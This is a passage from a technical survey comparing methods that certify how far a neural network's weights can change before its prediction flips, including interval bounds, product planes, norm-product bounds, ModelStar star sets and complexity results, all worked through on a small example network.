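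Sosnin and colleagues also had to bound the gradients used to update the weights during training. Their tightest bounds came from using either IBP or the extended CROWN for the forward pass, which computes the outputs, and IBP for the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Linear bounds on the backward pass were looser because they must enclose the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. They cite work by Wei and others showing that linear bounds on softmax can be orders of magnitude looser than the constant bounds 0 and 1. Certifying a trained network's prediction requires no gradients, so only the forward-pass result applies, and they do not say which of the two methods is better for that pass.

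### Treating the weights as inputs

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, avoid interval coefficients. They represent a network as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU. The network's input and weights are independent nodes, which no other node feeds into. The backward calculation starts at the output and continues until only independent nodes remain. An altered weight is therefore one of the unknowns in the final linear function, and the coefficients computed along the way are ordinary numbers with definite signs.

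The price is that the multiplication itself now needs a relaxation. Xu and colleagues take it from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, contain attention layers that multiply two quantities which both depend on the input. Shi and colleagues enclose such a product between two planes. For a weight v and an activation z, the planes are

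v_L z + z_L v − v_L z_L ≤ vz ≤ v_U z + z_L v − v_U z_L.

The left inequality holds because vz minus the lower plane equals (v − v_L)(z − z_L), a product of two non-negative numbers. Likewise, the upper plane minus vz equals (v_U − v)(z − z_L). For a non-negative activation, the minimum of the lower plane and the maximum of the upper plane equal the endpoints of the exact interval product. The planes are therefore at least as tight as interval bounds, and they also preserve information about how the product depends on each factor.

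In the example network, the method uses the lower plane for A's logit and the upper plane for B's. With v_A and v_B for the two second-layer weights, the margin is at least

(0.5 − 2ε)w + (2 − ε)(v_A − v_B) − (2 − ε)(0.5 − 2ε).

The first weight w now appears only once because its coefficients from A and B have been combined. For ε below 0.25, the expression is smallest when w = 2 − ε and v_A − v_B = 0.5 − 2ε, and its value there is the true minimum.

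This result depends on which factor takes which role in the formula of Shi and colleagues. Exchanging v and z leaves the lower plane unchanged but changes the upper plane to z_U v + v_L z − v_L z_U. This plane is also a valid upper bound, and its average gap above the product over the rectangle is the same. But in this example the gap is largest where it has to be small, and the certified radius drops to about 0.204.

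| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Value at ε = 0.1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint-radius intervals | 1 − 5.5ε − 2ε² | 0.43 | 0.171 |
| Exact interval product | 1 − 5.5ε | 0.45 | 0.182 |
| Product planes, factors exchanged | 1 − 4.5ε − 2ε² | 0.53 | 0.204 |
| Product planes as printed above | 1 − 4.5ε + 2ε² | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Interval coefficients, applied to the margin | 1 − 4.5ε + 2ε² | 0.57 | 0.25 |

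The two methods that reach 0.25 do so because the network is small and its ReLUs are stable. In general, the gap between a product and its plane can be as large as the width of the weight interval times the width of the activation interval. In the 100-unit network above, with an activation between 0 and 12 and a weight interval of width 0.02, the gap can be up to 0.24 for one product, and each unit sums 100 products. Wide activation intervals therefore loosen this method's bounds too.

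The method needs those intervals before it can draw any planes. Xu and colleagues either compute them with a separate backward calculation for each layer or take them from IBP, which is faster but gives wider intervals and looser planes. Once the linear function is complete, the last step resembles the single-layer case. If every weight can move by up to ε, the lower bound is the function's value at the trained weights minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the weight coefficients.

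Xu and colleagues also address the defect of Fast-Lin from the previous section, that its lower line falls below zero. They state that a lower line with a slope of 0 makes the relaxation of an unstable ReLU provably tighter than its interval bounds. CROWN instead uses a slope of 1 if the upper end of the interval is farther from zero than the lower end, and 0 otherwise.

On larger models, Shi and colleagues report certified radii significantly larger than those from IBP. They perturbed the inputs of Transformers, not the weights, so their result supports the product planes but doesn't show how tight they are for perturbed weights. Xu and colleagues did apply the method to weights, in a three-layer network with 64, 64 and 10 units, but they used it to train the network so that small weight changes have little effect on its loss.

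### Weights shared across positions

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in an image. A 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image has nine weights and fits in 676 positions. Changing one weight changes the outputs at all 676 positions. The single-layer analysis assumes that every unit has its own row of weights, which is not true of a convolutional layer.

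Certificates that ignore weight sharing are still sound. They treat each use of a weight as a separate weight, so nine uncertain numbers become 6,084. The enlarged perturbation set includes every real change, in which all copies of a weight move together, but also many that cannot occur.

Allowing for these impossible changes can shrink the certified radius considerably. Suppose that a filter weight w multiplies an input of 3 at one position and 2 at another, and that the margin depends on the difference, 3w − 2w. Changing w by ε changes the margin by ε, but if the two copies of w can change independently by up to ε each, the worst-case change is 5ε, and the certified radius is a fifth of what it should be.

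Weng and colleagues don't discuss shared weights when they extend their theorem to convolutional layers. The backward algorithm of Xu and colleagues can handle them, because it adds up the coefficients from all paths that lead to the same node. A shared weight can be a single node, so the coefficients 3 and −2 combine to 1 before the program takes absolute values. IBP has no such step, because it bounds the output at each position separately.

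Sharing a weight reduces the worst change only when its coefficients have different signs. If the margin depended on 3w + 2w, the worst change would be 5ε with or without sharing. Sharing also doesn't help in a network that averages a filter's outputs over all positions and gives the average a single coefficient, because non-negative activations then produce coefficients of the same sign.

If earlier layers have also changed, the activations are uncertain and differ from position to position, so each product needs its own pair of planes. The coefficients on the shared weight are still added at one node, so they can cancel, but the gaps between the products and their planes add up over all the positions.

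## What does a direct worst-case formula give instead?

The methods described so far must carry intervals or lines through the network again for every ε they test. Tsai and colleagues instead use a product of norms to bound how far the margin can fall when weights change. For one altered layer, this norm-product bound needs only the trained weights and one ordinary pass of the input through the network.

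### From a weight change to a change in the margin

Suppose only layer N of an L-layer network changes, and let a again be the known vector that enters it. Each weighted sum in layer N changes by at most ε‖a‖₁, as in the single-layer method. ReLU cannot enlarge this change, because its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do.

A unit in the next layer multiplies each incoming error by a weight and adds the results. In the worst case, all the incoming errors are equally large and push the sum in the same direction. The unit's error is then the largest incoming error times the sum of the absolute values of the unit's weights, which form one row of the layer's matrix. Each later layer k therefore multiplies the largest error by at most Rₖ, the largest such sum among the rows of its matrix.

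At the output, the logit of the reference class c minus the logit of a rival j depends only on the difference between rows c and j of the last matrix. Let D_j be the 1-norm of that difference. The single-layer theorem is then

fall in f_c − f_j ≤ ε · ‖a‖₁ · ∏ Rₖ · D_j, with k running from N + 1 to L − 1.

If the last layer itself changes, the final-layer lemma limits the fall to 2ε‖a‖₁, the exact worst case found earlier for layer 10 of the ten-layer networks.

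Tsai and colleagues assume that the activation function is non-negative, non-decreasing and 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than its input does. ReLU satisfies all three conditions. The single-layer derivation uses only the last condition, so it also holds for functions with negative outputs, such as tanh. The other two matter when several layers change. The theorems leave out biases, but fixed biases cancel when we subtract a unit's trained value from its altered value.

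### A radius by division

Nothing that multiplies ε in the single-layer formula depends on ε. The certified radius against rival j is therefore

(f_c − f_j) / (‖a‖₁ · ∏ Rₖ · D_j),

and the smallest of these values over all rivals is the certified radius for the input. This takes no bisection, and a program can compute the row sums once and reuse them for every input.

A rival class other than the runner-up can have the smallest radius. If one rival trails the top class by 1 with D_j = 1 and another trails it by 2 with D_j = 4, the second has half the radius of the first. Tsai and colleagues suggest the margin between the top two classes as an indicator of robustness, but a certificate must cover all the rival classes.

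In the example network, the input is 1 and the second layer has two rows, with sums 1 and 0.5, so its largest row sum is 1. The rows of the third layer are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their difference has a 1-norm of 2. If only the first weight changes, the margin falls by at most

ε · 1 · 1 · 2 = 2ε.

The trained margin is 1, so the certified radius is 0.5, compared with 2/3 for plain intervals and a true tolerance of 2.

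### Row sums or column sums?

The printed theorems are inconsistent about which matrix norm they use. Tsai and colleagues define the (1,∞) norm of a matrix as its largest column sum of absolute values, so the same norm of the transposed matrix is the largest row sum. Their single-layer theorem includes the transpose, but the general error term for their multi-layer theorems omits it.

The appendix confirms that row sums are correct, because the proofs of all three theorems use the transposed matrix. The derivation above also requires row sums. Suppose a later layer has one unit that adds the outputs of 100 earlier units, each with weight 1. If every output rises by 0.01, the sum rises by 1. The row sum is 100, which gives the correct rise of 1, but the largest column sum is 1, which gives a rise of only 0.01. A program that used column sums could therefore issue false certificates.

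The mistake would not show up in the example network. Its second layer has a column sum of 1.5, which gives a radius of 1/3, and this is safe because it is below the correct radius of 0.5.

Column sums do apply to the layers before the altered one, where they limit how much the 1-norm of the activations can grow from one layer to the next. Tsai and colleagues use them in a training loss to bound ‖a‖₁ from the network's input.

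### Several altered layers

When several layers change, the error in a layer's weighted sums has two parts. With hats marking altered values, W for the layer's weights and z for its input,

Ŵẑ − Wz = W(ẑ − z) + (Ŵ − W)ẑ.

The first part is the error from earlier layers, which passes through the trained weights and grows by at most the largest row sum. The second part is new and is at most ε‖ẑ‖₁ for each unit. The multi-layer theorem follows the new error from each altered layer to the output and adds the results:

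fall in f_c − f_j ≤ Σ εₖ · ‖z*ₖ₋₁‖₁ · ∏ R_m · D_j + 2ε_L‖z*_L₋₁‖₁.

The sum runs over the altered layers k before the last layer, and m runs from k + 1 to L − 1. The final term applies only if the last layer changes. Each layer may have its own limit εₖ. The vector z* is a layer's output under the permitted weight changes that maximize its 1-norm.

In the example network, the first layer again contributes 2ε. The first unit can output at most 2 + ε, so the second layer contributes 2ε(2 + ε). The margin is therefore at least

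1 − 6ε − 2ε²,

which is positive for ε below about 0.158. The true tolerance is 0.25. Division no longer gives the radius, because the activations now depend on ε. Here the radius is the root of a quadratic, and for deeper networks a program can search for it.

### A gap in the multi-layer proof

To find z*, Tsai and colleagues raise every altered weight by its limit, except in the first layer, where they raise weights with positive inputs and lower those with negative inputs. This maximises the output of the first altered layer. It may not maximise the outputs of later layers, because a higher activation lowers any later sum that it enters with a negative weight.

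The error can produce a false certificate, as in the following small network. The input is 1, and two first-layer units, p and q, each have weight 1. The second layer has one unit that copies p and 30 units that each compute p − q, which is 0. The last layer passes the copy to class A with weight 1, and all its other weights are 0. Class A's logit is 1 and class B's is 0, so the margin is 1.

Suppose the first and last layers can change by up to 0.1. The largest row sum in the second layer is 2 and the output rows differ by 1, so the first layer contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Raising both first-layer weights by 0.1 gives p = q = 1.1. The 30 differences stay at 0 and the second layer's output has a 1-norm of 1.1, so the last layer contributes 2 × 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.22. The theorem therefore guarantees a margin of at least 0.58.

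But p can rise to 1.1 while q falls to 0.9. Each of the 30 units then outputs 0.2, and together they output 6. If every weight into A falls by 0.1 and every weight into B rises by 0.1, the margin becomes

0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 6 = −0.32,

and the prediction changes to B.

Replacing ‖z*‖₁ with the sum of the upper interval bounds on the layer's outputs corrects the formula. In this network, that sum is 1.1 + 30 × 0.2 = 7.1, which makes the total possible fall 1.62 and removes the false certificate. The formula needs no correction for two adjacent altered layers, because only the maximum activations of the first altered layer matter, so the figure of 0.158 for the example network is sound.

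### What the formula discards

In the example network, the margin changes at half the rate of the first weight. Plain intervals give a rate of 1.5 because they ignore that the two logits move together. The norm-product bound also replaces B's row sum of 0.5 with the largest row sum in the layer, which raises the rate to 2. This is four times the true rate, mostly because the bound ignores signs and partly because it treats every unit like the most sensitive one. When both layers change, the midpoint-radius intervals give 1 − 5.5ε − 2ε², and the same replacement raises 5.5 to 6.

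When only one layer is altered, plain intervals are never looser than the norm-product bound if they use the difference between the last layer's two rows directly. This is because each interval widens according to its own unit's row, while the norm-product bound applies the largest row sum to every unit.

The formula also counts the weights of units that ReLU keeps switched off. Suppose the second layer of the example network gains a unit with an incoming weight of −10 and equal outgoing weights to A and B. The first unit's output is never negative, so the new unit always outputs zero and the true tolerance for the first weight remains 2. But the largest row sum rises to 10, which reduces the formula's certified radius from 0.5 to 0.05. Interval arithmetic bounds the new unit's output at zero, so it still certifies 2/3.

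Tsai and colleagues extend the theorem to convolutional layers by writing each convolution as a large matrix, which loosens the bound further. Their error term contains the 1-norm of the layer's whole input, although each unit depends on only a small patch. For a 3-by-3 filter on a 28-by-28 image with equal pixels, the image's 1-norm is about 87 times that of a patch. Using the largest 1-norm of any patch instead would remove this excess and keep the bound sound.

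### Is the bound tight?

Tsai and colleagues describe their result as "an intuitive and tight worst-case analysis" and contrast it with the more complicated bounds of Weng and colleagues. The analysis is intuitive, but it is tight only for certain layers and networks.

The formula is always exact for the last layer. It is also exact for the second-to-last layer if every unit whose weights to the two classes differ stays switched on. No later row sum enters the calculation, and the units' errors can all reach their worst values together. In the example network, changing only the second layer gives a maximum fall of 2 × 2ε = 4ε and a radius of 0.25, which is the true tolerance.

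Earlier layers need stronger conditions. For a three-layer network with an altered first layer, the appendix names two cases in which the inequalities become equalities: the rows of the second matrix all have the same 1-norm, and the final weights are all positive with one class's row larger in every entry. The units must also stay on, and a single set of errors must push all of them in the harmful direction. The last requirement holds if the second layer has no negative weights.

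A variant of the example network meets all these conditions. Both second-layer weights are 1, and A adds the two outputs with weight 1 while B adds them with weight 0.5. For a positive first weight w, the margin is 2w − w = w. It starts at 2 and falls by exactly ε, matching the formula, so the certified radius equals the true tolerance of 2.

If the second layer of this variant changes too, the smallest margin is (2 − ε)(1 − ε) = 2 − 3ε + ε² for ε up to 1. The multi-layer theorem gives the lower value 2 − 3ε − ε² because it combines the loss from lowering w with a second-layer error computed for a raised w, and w cannot be both lowered and raised. The theorem's radius is therefore about 0.56, while the true tolerance is 1.

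### The same network with different weights

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Bounds based on ordinary norms of the weights ignore this symmetry and can become arbitrarily pessimistic, as Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues point out in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024).

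Suppose we rescale the second unit in the example network's second layer. Its incoming weight becomes 0.5μ and its outgoing weight 1/μ. The true tolerance of the first weight stays at 2, since every value of that weight gives the same logits as before. The norm-product radius becomes

1 / (max(1, 0.5μ) · (1 + 1/μ)).

It is 0.5 at μ = 1, rises to 2/3 at μ = 2, where the two row sums are equal, and falls to about 0.18 at μ = 10. A program could therefore rescale the layers after the altered one to obtain a larger certificate for the original network. It must not rescale the altered weights themselves, because that would change what ε means.

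The bound of Gonon and colleagues avoids this dependence. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and collect the products in a vector Φ. If no weight changes sign, the 1-norm of the change in the outputs is at most

max(‖x‖_∞, 1) · ‖Φ(Ŵ) − Φ(W)‖₁,

where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in the input. In the example network, a change of ε in the first weight alters the two nonzero path products by ε and 0.5ε, so the radius is 2/3. With two altered layers it is about 0.171. The bound also covers networks with pooling and skip connections, but not attention.

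The sign condition, which Gonon and colleagues show is essential, limits its use as a certificate. A perturbation set satisfies the condition only if ε is no larger than the smallest absolute value among the altered weights, and trained networks often contain weights very close to zero. The condition suits changes such as pruning, which sets weights to zero, better than arbitrary changes to every weight.

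Another version, which appears in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), uses spectral norms. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the change Uᵢ in each of n layers has a spectral norm of at most 1/n of that layer's own, then for a fixed input the Euclidean length of the change in the outputs is at most

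e · ‖x‖₂ · ∏‖Wᵢ‖₂ · Σ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂,

where e is about 2.718. This measure suits a perturbation set with a limit on every weight poorly. If all weights in a matrix change by ε, the spectral norm of the change can reach ε times the square root of the number of weights. For the 802,816 weights in the first layer of the MNIST network described earlier, that is 896ε.

### The smallest change that produces a given output

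A certificate specifies how much the weights can change safely. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) solve the reverse problem of finding the smallest change to a single layer that has a chosen effect. They measure a change by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

Suppose we want the network to output a particular logit vector at one input. If the layers after layer N are locally invertible, we can work backwards from those logits to find the change d that layer N's weighted sums must undergo. The smallest weight change that produces d is

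ΔW = d aᵀ / ‖a‖₂², with size ‖d‖₂ / ‖a‖₂.

For several inputs at once, the theorem replaces aᵀ/‖a‖₂² with the pseudoinverse of the matrix whose columns are the layer's input vectors.

In the example network, A and B tie at 1.5 if A's sum in the second layer falls by 0.5 and B's rises by 0.5. The layer's input is 2, so A's weight must fall by 0.25 and B's must rise by 0.25. These changes define the layer's true tolerance, and their Frobenius norm is about 0.354.

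Changing the first weight cannot produce this tie, because that weight moves both logits in a fixed ratio of two to one, so no value of it makes both equal 1.5. Evans and Tanner also acknowledge that ReLU generally violates the theorem's invertibility condition, except where the relevant values stay positive.

Even where it applies, the closed form gives only the smallest weight change for one chosen output. This isn't a certificate, because a smaller change may make the prediction fail through another output. Unless the chosen output is known to need the smallest change, the result is an upper limit on the tolerance, which a successful attack also gives.

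No closed form exists when several layers can change, but Evans and Tanner prove that allowing more layers to change never increases the smallest total change required, because any change that works with fewer layers is still available.

### A Lipschitz constant for the weights

The second main theorem of Evans and Tanner does give a certificate. Suppose that, at a fixed input, the p-norm of the change in the logits is at most L_θ times the p-norm of the change Δθ in all the weights. Any weight change that alters the predicted class must then satisfy

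margin ≤ 2^((p−1)/p) · L_θ · ‖Δθ‖_p.

Any smaller change is safe. The factor in front arises because the reference logit can fall while a rival logit rises. The factor is √2 for Euclidean length and approaches 2 as p grows. The p-norm then approaches the largest change to any single weight, which is the ε used above.

The hard part is finding L_θ. If several layers change, no single constant covers all weight settings. In the example network, the logit of A is the product of two weights, so its slope grows with both. Within the perturbation set, the slopes with respect to the two weights add up to at most 3 + 2ε, so the certified radius solves 2ε(3 + 2ε) = 1, which gives ε ≈ 0.151.

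| Closed formula | Radius, first weight only | Radius, first and second layers |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-product bound | 0.5 | 0.158 |
| Path products | 0.667 | 0.171 |
| Spectral norms | 0.233 | 0.066 |
| Lipschitz constant, largest weight change | 0.5 | 0.151 |
| True tolerance | 2 | 0.25 |

When only one layer is altered and distance is measured by Euclidean length, Evans and Tanner take L_θ to be ‖a‖₂ times the spectral norm of the product of all later weight matrices. This is correct for their ten-layer test network because it has no nonlinear units, but with ReLU units it can be too small. For example, if a value t enters two ReLU units with weights 1 and −1 and the next layer adds their outputs, the product of the matrices is zero, but the output is |t|. Multiplying the separate spectral norms gives 2, which is a safe constant. For larger trained networks, Evans and Tanner estimate L_θ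 from the slope at the trained weights. The slope may be higher elsewhere in the perturbation set, so this estimate alone does not give a guarantee.

Evans and Tanner criticise the 2021 theorems for not giving the harmful weight change itself and for being "far less precise", because the theorems assume the worst case in every layer. The example network supports the second criticism. But it compares the norm-product bound with their exact formula for one chosen output, and a certificate has to assume the worst case. Their Lipschitz theorem is more comparable to the 2021 theorems, and they concede that its constant can grow exponentially with depth when it is built up layer by layer.

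## How close do certificates come to a network's true tolerance?

A certified radius equals the true tolerance only if the program finds the exact minimum over the perturbation set. Theorems in complexity theory limit how efficiently any program can do this, but they concern different versions of the problem.

### How hard is the exact problem?

With one altered layer, exact certification is as hard as exact verification against altered inputs, because each problem can be converted into the other. As in the single-layer method, a change to layer N acts on the later layers like an arbitrary disturbance of layer N's outputs, so a complete method for altered inputs also solves the weight problem. Conversely, any network whose inputs range from 0 to 1 can be given a new first layer that receives the number 1 and has weights of 0.5, each of which can move by up to 0.5. This layer can output any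 vector with entries between 0 and 1, so a certificate against these weight changes covers every input of the original network.

Wurm lists the problem of ruling out harmful inputs to a ReLU network as co-NP-complete. A harmful input is quick to check once found, but no algorithm can rule out harmful inputs in polynomial time for every network unless P = NP. Exact certification of one altered layer is also co-NP-complete.

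Wurm defines two problems for networks with several altered layers. The fault problem asks whether any permitted combination of parameters and input drives the output into a specified region. The safety problem asks whether every permitted combination keeps the output inside a specified region. The fault problem is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class ∃ℝ contains NP, and researchers generally believe it is larger. The fault problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even when every unit is linear, although linear programming can solve it for such networks if the parameters are fixed. For ReLU networks, the safety problem is complete for the complementary class, ∀ℝ.

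Both results hold for a single fixed input. They also hold if the permitted ranges shrink at any chosen polynomial rate as the number of parameters grows, so shrinking them at such a rate does not make the worst cases tractable.

The proof uses weights as the unknowns in a system of equations. If the input is 1, a unit with one incoming weight outputs that weight. Suppose two such units output p and q, and the system requires pq = 1. A third weight, t, multiplies p and also multiplies the input, so its value can be read at the output. The conditions t = q and tp = 1 then force pq = 1. Equations of this kind, combined with sums, are enough to make the problem ∃ℝ-complete.

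The construction needs a weight that appears in two places, which happens in convolutional layers but not in fully connected ones. Wurm leaves open how hard the problem is when every weight appears only once, which is the version Weng and colleagues pose for fully connected networks. This version is at least as hard as the single-layer problem if ε may differ between layers, but nobody has shown that it is ∃ℝ-hard. The case of a single uncertain parameter is also open.

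The theorem also limits the use of mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Many complete verifiers for altered inputs translate a network into such a program, but according to Wurm, no translation of polynomial size exists for the parameter problem unless ∃ℝ = NP. If each weight can take only finitely many stored values, however, one pass through the network is enough to check any proposed fault for a fixed input, so the fault problem is back in NP.

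Soltanalian studies instead whether networks that are hard to verify depend on finely tuned weights, so that a little noise would remove the difficulty. Every weight and bias receives Gaussian noise once and is then rounded. With these values fixed, the verifier must decide whether the output stays at or below a threshold for every input in a box. No sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently (NP ⊆ BPP). This result holds even for networks with one hidden layer, with noise of standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005).

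The proof encodes a logical formula with m clauses in a network. The largest output lies at least m/60 above the threshold if some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and at least m/60 below it if every assignment violates at least a tenth of them. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but at this noise level it grows more slowly than the m/60 margin, so the noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Adding the front layer described above extends the result to weight certificates for one altered layer followed by noisy but fixed layers.

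Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The theorems also don't rule out sound methods that are sometimes inconclusive, and how often that happens on trained networks is an empirical question.

### Star sets keep more of the dependence

ModelStar, the method of Zubair and colleagues, tracks the possible outputs of each layer as a star set:

{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, where Cα ≤ d }.

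The vector c is the centre, the vectors vⱼ are directions, and the coefficients αⱼ must satisfy the linear constraints Cα ≤ d. For an altered layer with a known input, αⱼ is the change to one weight and vⱼ is how much the layer's outputs change per unit change in that weight. In the example network, changing the first weight gives the star set 2 + α, with α between −ε and ε.

One coefficient can also describe linked changes, such as a fault that raises one weight by α and another by α/2. Each weight can have its own limits, whereas the bounds of Weng and colleagues and of Tsai and colleagues apply a single limit to a whole row or matrix.

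Since the layer's input a is known, its output before ReLU is linear in the weight changes, and the star set contains exactly the outputs that those changes can produce. The first layer of the MNIST network would need 802,816 directions, one for each weight. But each weight in a fully connected layer affects only one unit, so merging the changes in each row into a single coefficient between −ε‖a‖₁ and ε‖a‖₁ reduces this to 1,024 directions without changing the set. This set is the same box of intervals that the single-layer method of Weng and colleagues starts from, so any advantage of ModelStar must come from the later layers.

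A convolutional layer is different because each weight affects many units. ModelStar can still enclose the star set in a box with one direction for each unit. This saves memory if the layer has far more weights than units, but the box is larger than the original set. In the earlier example, where the margin depends on 3w − 2w, the box lets the two contributions vary independently, so the margin can change by up to 5ε instead of ε.

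To carry a star set through a fixed linear layer, ModelStar multiplies the centre and every direction by the layer's weights and adds the bias to the centre. This step is exact. At an unstable ReLU whose input y lies between l and u, the approximate star method introduces a new coefficient β for the output, with three constraints:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ y and β ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l).

These constraints enclose the ReLU curve in a triangle. Fast-Lin uses the same upper line but only one lower line, which falls below the triangle.

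A small case shows the benefit of keeping both lower constraints. Suppose two units receive the same sum y, which lies between −1 and 3. One is an ordinary unstable ReLU, and the other has a bias of 2, so it always outputs y + 2. Let the margin be

ReLU(y) − 0.5(y + 2) + 1.1.

Its true minimum is 0.1, at y = 0. Fast-Lin replaces ReLU(y) with 0.75y, which gives a lower bound of −0.15. A lower line with slope 1 gives −0.4, and slope 0 gives −1.4. The star set enforces both β ≥ 0 and β ≥ y, so its minimum is 0.1 and it certifies the prediction. A single line with slope 0.5 would also give 0.1, but a method with a fixed rule for choosing the slope may not find it.

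At the output, ModelStar solves a linear program for each rival class to check whether the star set contains a point where that class ties or wins. This compares the logits directly and preserves their shared dependence on the altered weights. ModelStar also solves linear programs to find the bounds l and u in the hidden layers, which is part of why it often takes longer than the older method.

The method also has an exact mode, which splits the star set in two at each unstable ReLU, one part for the unit switched on and one for it switched off. With one altered layer and no boxing losses, this mode would find the true answer, but the number of sets can double at every unstable unit. Zubair and colleagues therefore use the approximate mode in their experiments.

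### A second altered layer

When a second layer changes, its weight changes multiply coefficients that are already in the star set. In the example network, let the first weight change by α and the two second-layer weights by β₁ and β₂. The margin is then

1 + 0.5α + 2β₁ − 2β₂ + αβ₁ − αβ₂.

The last two terms are not linear, so a star set cannot represent them directly. ModelStar treats each product as a new, independent coefficient, which ranges from the smallest to the largest of the four products of the factors' endpoints. Here, both products lie between −ε² and ε². ModelStar then encloses the combined effect of all the products in a box, which adds at most one direction for each unit.

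For ε up to the certified radius, this gives a smallest margin of

1 − 4.5ε − 2ε²,

and a certified radius of about 0.204. The true minimum is 1 − 4.5ε + 2ε². The difference arises because the most harmful change has α = −ε, β₁ = −ε and β₂ = ε. The two product terms then add 2ε² to the margin, while ModelStar allows them to subtract 2ε².

Linear constraints could recover this loss. Shi and colleagues bound a product with planes that link its value to both factors, and a star set can hold such constraints. In the example network, adding them would raise the radius to the true 0.25. But the boxing step would discard them, because it works only on coefficients with no constraints beyond a lower and an upper limit.

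### How many images receive a certificate?

Zubair and colleagues tested ModelStar on the MNIST network with six linear layers, using 20 images of each digit. The table combines their results with those from the later run by Tumlin and colleagues on a network with the same layer sizes.

| Network and altered layers | Largest change, % of weight range | Images | Certified by ModelStar | Certified by method of Weng and colleagues |
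|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, layer 1 | 0.03 | 200 | 189 | 52 |
| MNIST, layer 4 (later run) | 0.2 | 100 | 69 | 13 |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 0.01 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

These counts bound how many safe predictions each method fails to certify. In the first row, between 189 and 200 predictions are safe, so ModelStar misses at most 11. For VGG19, a much larger network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, ModelStar misses at most five and the older method misses at least seven. The bound for layer 4 is looser, and ModelStar may miss up to 31 safe predictions there.

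A high certification rate at one ε doesn't show how close the certified radius is to the true tolerance. An image certified at 0.03% might tolerate 0.04% or 3%. Narrowing this range would require an attack on the same images and layers, which Zubair and colleagues did not run. They expect a noticeable gap between their bounds and the behaviour of randomly altered networks, and a smaller one between their bounds and the true worst case, but they leave its size to further research.

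The comparison also depends on a reimplementation, because Zubair and colleagues found no code at the repository named in the 2020 paper and wrote their own version from the published algorithm. The last layer provides a partial check of that version. ModelStar, linear relaxation and the norm-product bound should all be exact there, and the experiments gave similar results for all three. This check doesn't test the code that handles ReLU.

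If the reimplementation bounds each class separately, as the test printed in the 2020 paper does, some of ModelStar's advantage comes from comparing the logits directly, which Fast-Lin can also do. The run by Tumlin and colleagues is not an independent check on this, because three of the four ModelStar authors took part in it.

For some of the tested changes to both the third and fourth layers of the MNIST network, ModelStar certified all 200 images and the older method certified none. The changes tested on this pair were small, from 0.001% to 0.03% of the third layer's weight range, compared with 0.05% to 0.2% when only the third layer changed.

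Zubair and colleagues left the norm-product bound out of the two-layer tests, saying that Tsai and colleagues give no way to bound the output in this case. But the multi-layer theorem, corrected where necessary, does bound the fall in the margin, so it could have served as a third method.

For convolutional layers, Zubair and colleagues found no existing method to compare theirs with. They perturbed one layer at a time in an MNIST network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and tested 20 images.

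| Convolutional layer | Weights | Units | Set after the altered layer | Largest tested change with all 20 images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6,272 | Exact | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1,152 | 3,136 | Exact | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 1,568 | Boxed | about 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,432 | 3,136 | Boxed | about 0.04% |
| 5 | 73,728 | 6,272 | Boxed | about 0.03% |

They attribute the sharp drop after the second layer mainly to boxing. This is plausible because the later layers have fewer ReLU layers after them and should otherwise suffer less from approximation. But the number of weights also quadruples with each layer after the second, and when more weights feed each unit, the same ε can cause a larger shift. Running the same layer with and without the box would separate the two effects.

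ModelStar also works for requirements other than a correct class. Zubair and colleagues tested one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, against several safety properties. ModelStar generally certified larger weight changes than the older method. Each property covers a range of inputs, but the tests used only the midpoint of each range, so the certificates do not establish the properties in full.

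Evans and Tanner bound a network's tolerance from above with their exact formula and from below with their Lipschitz theorem, and they report that the two limits are of the same order of magnitude. But the formula's invertibility condition usually excludes ReLUs that switch on or off, which is where other certificates lose most of their precision.

### The example network under every method

The example network's true tolerance is known, so each method's certificate can be compared with it. The table lists the largest ε that each method certifies.

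| Method | First weight only | First and second layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms | 0.233 | 0.066 |
| Lipschitz constant, largest weight change | 0.5 | 0.151 |
| Norm-product bound | 0.5 | 0.158 |
| Path products | 0.667 | 0.171 |
| Linear relaxation, then midpoint-radius intervals | 2 | 0.171 |
| Exact interval product | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| ModelStar | 2 | 0.204 |
| Product planes, factors exchanged | 2 | 0.204 |
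| Product planes | 2 | 0.25 |
| Interval coefficients, applied to the margin | 2 | 0.25 |
| True tolerance | 2 | 0.25 |

Linear relaxation certifies the value of 2 when the program bounds the margin directly, but only 0.667 when it bounds the two classes separately.

The methods differ less when both layers change. Changes to the second-layer weights then cause most of the damage, and most methods correctly account for their direct effect on the logits. The methods differ mainly in how they handle the first-layer weights, which matter much less at an ε near 0.2 than at an ε near 2.

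The order in the table may not hold for other networks. Every ReLU in the example stays on, so ModelStar gets no benefit from its triangles, and the product planes lose no tightness at the ReLUs. Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar only with the methods of Weng and colleagues and of Tsai and colleagues, so their experiments don't show whether ModelStar would beat product planes on a trained network.

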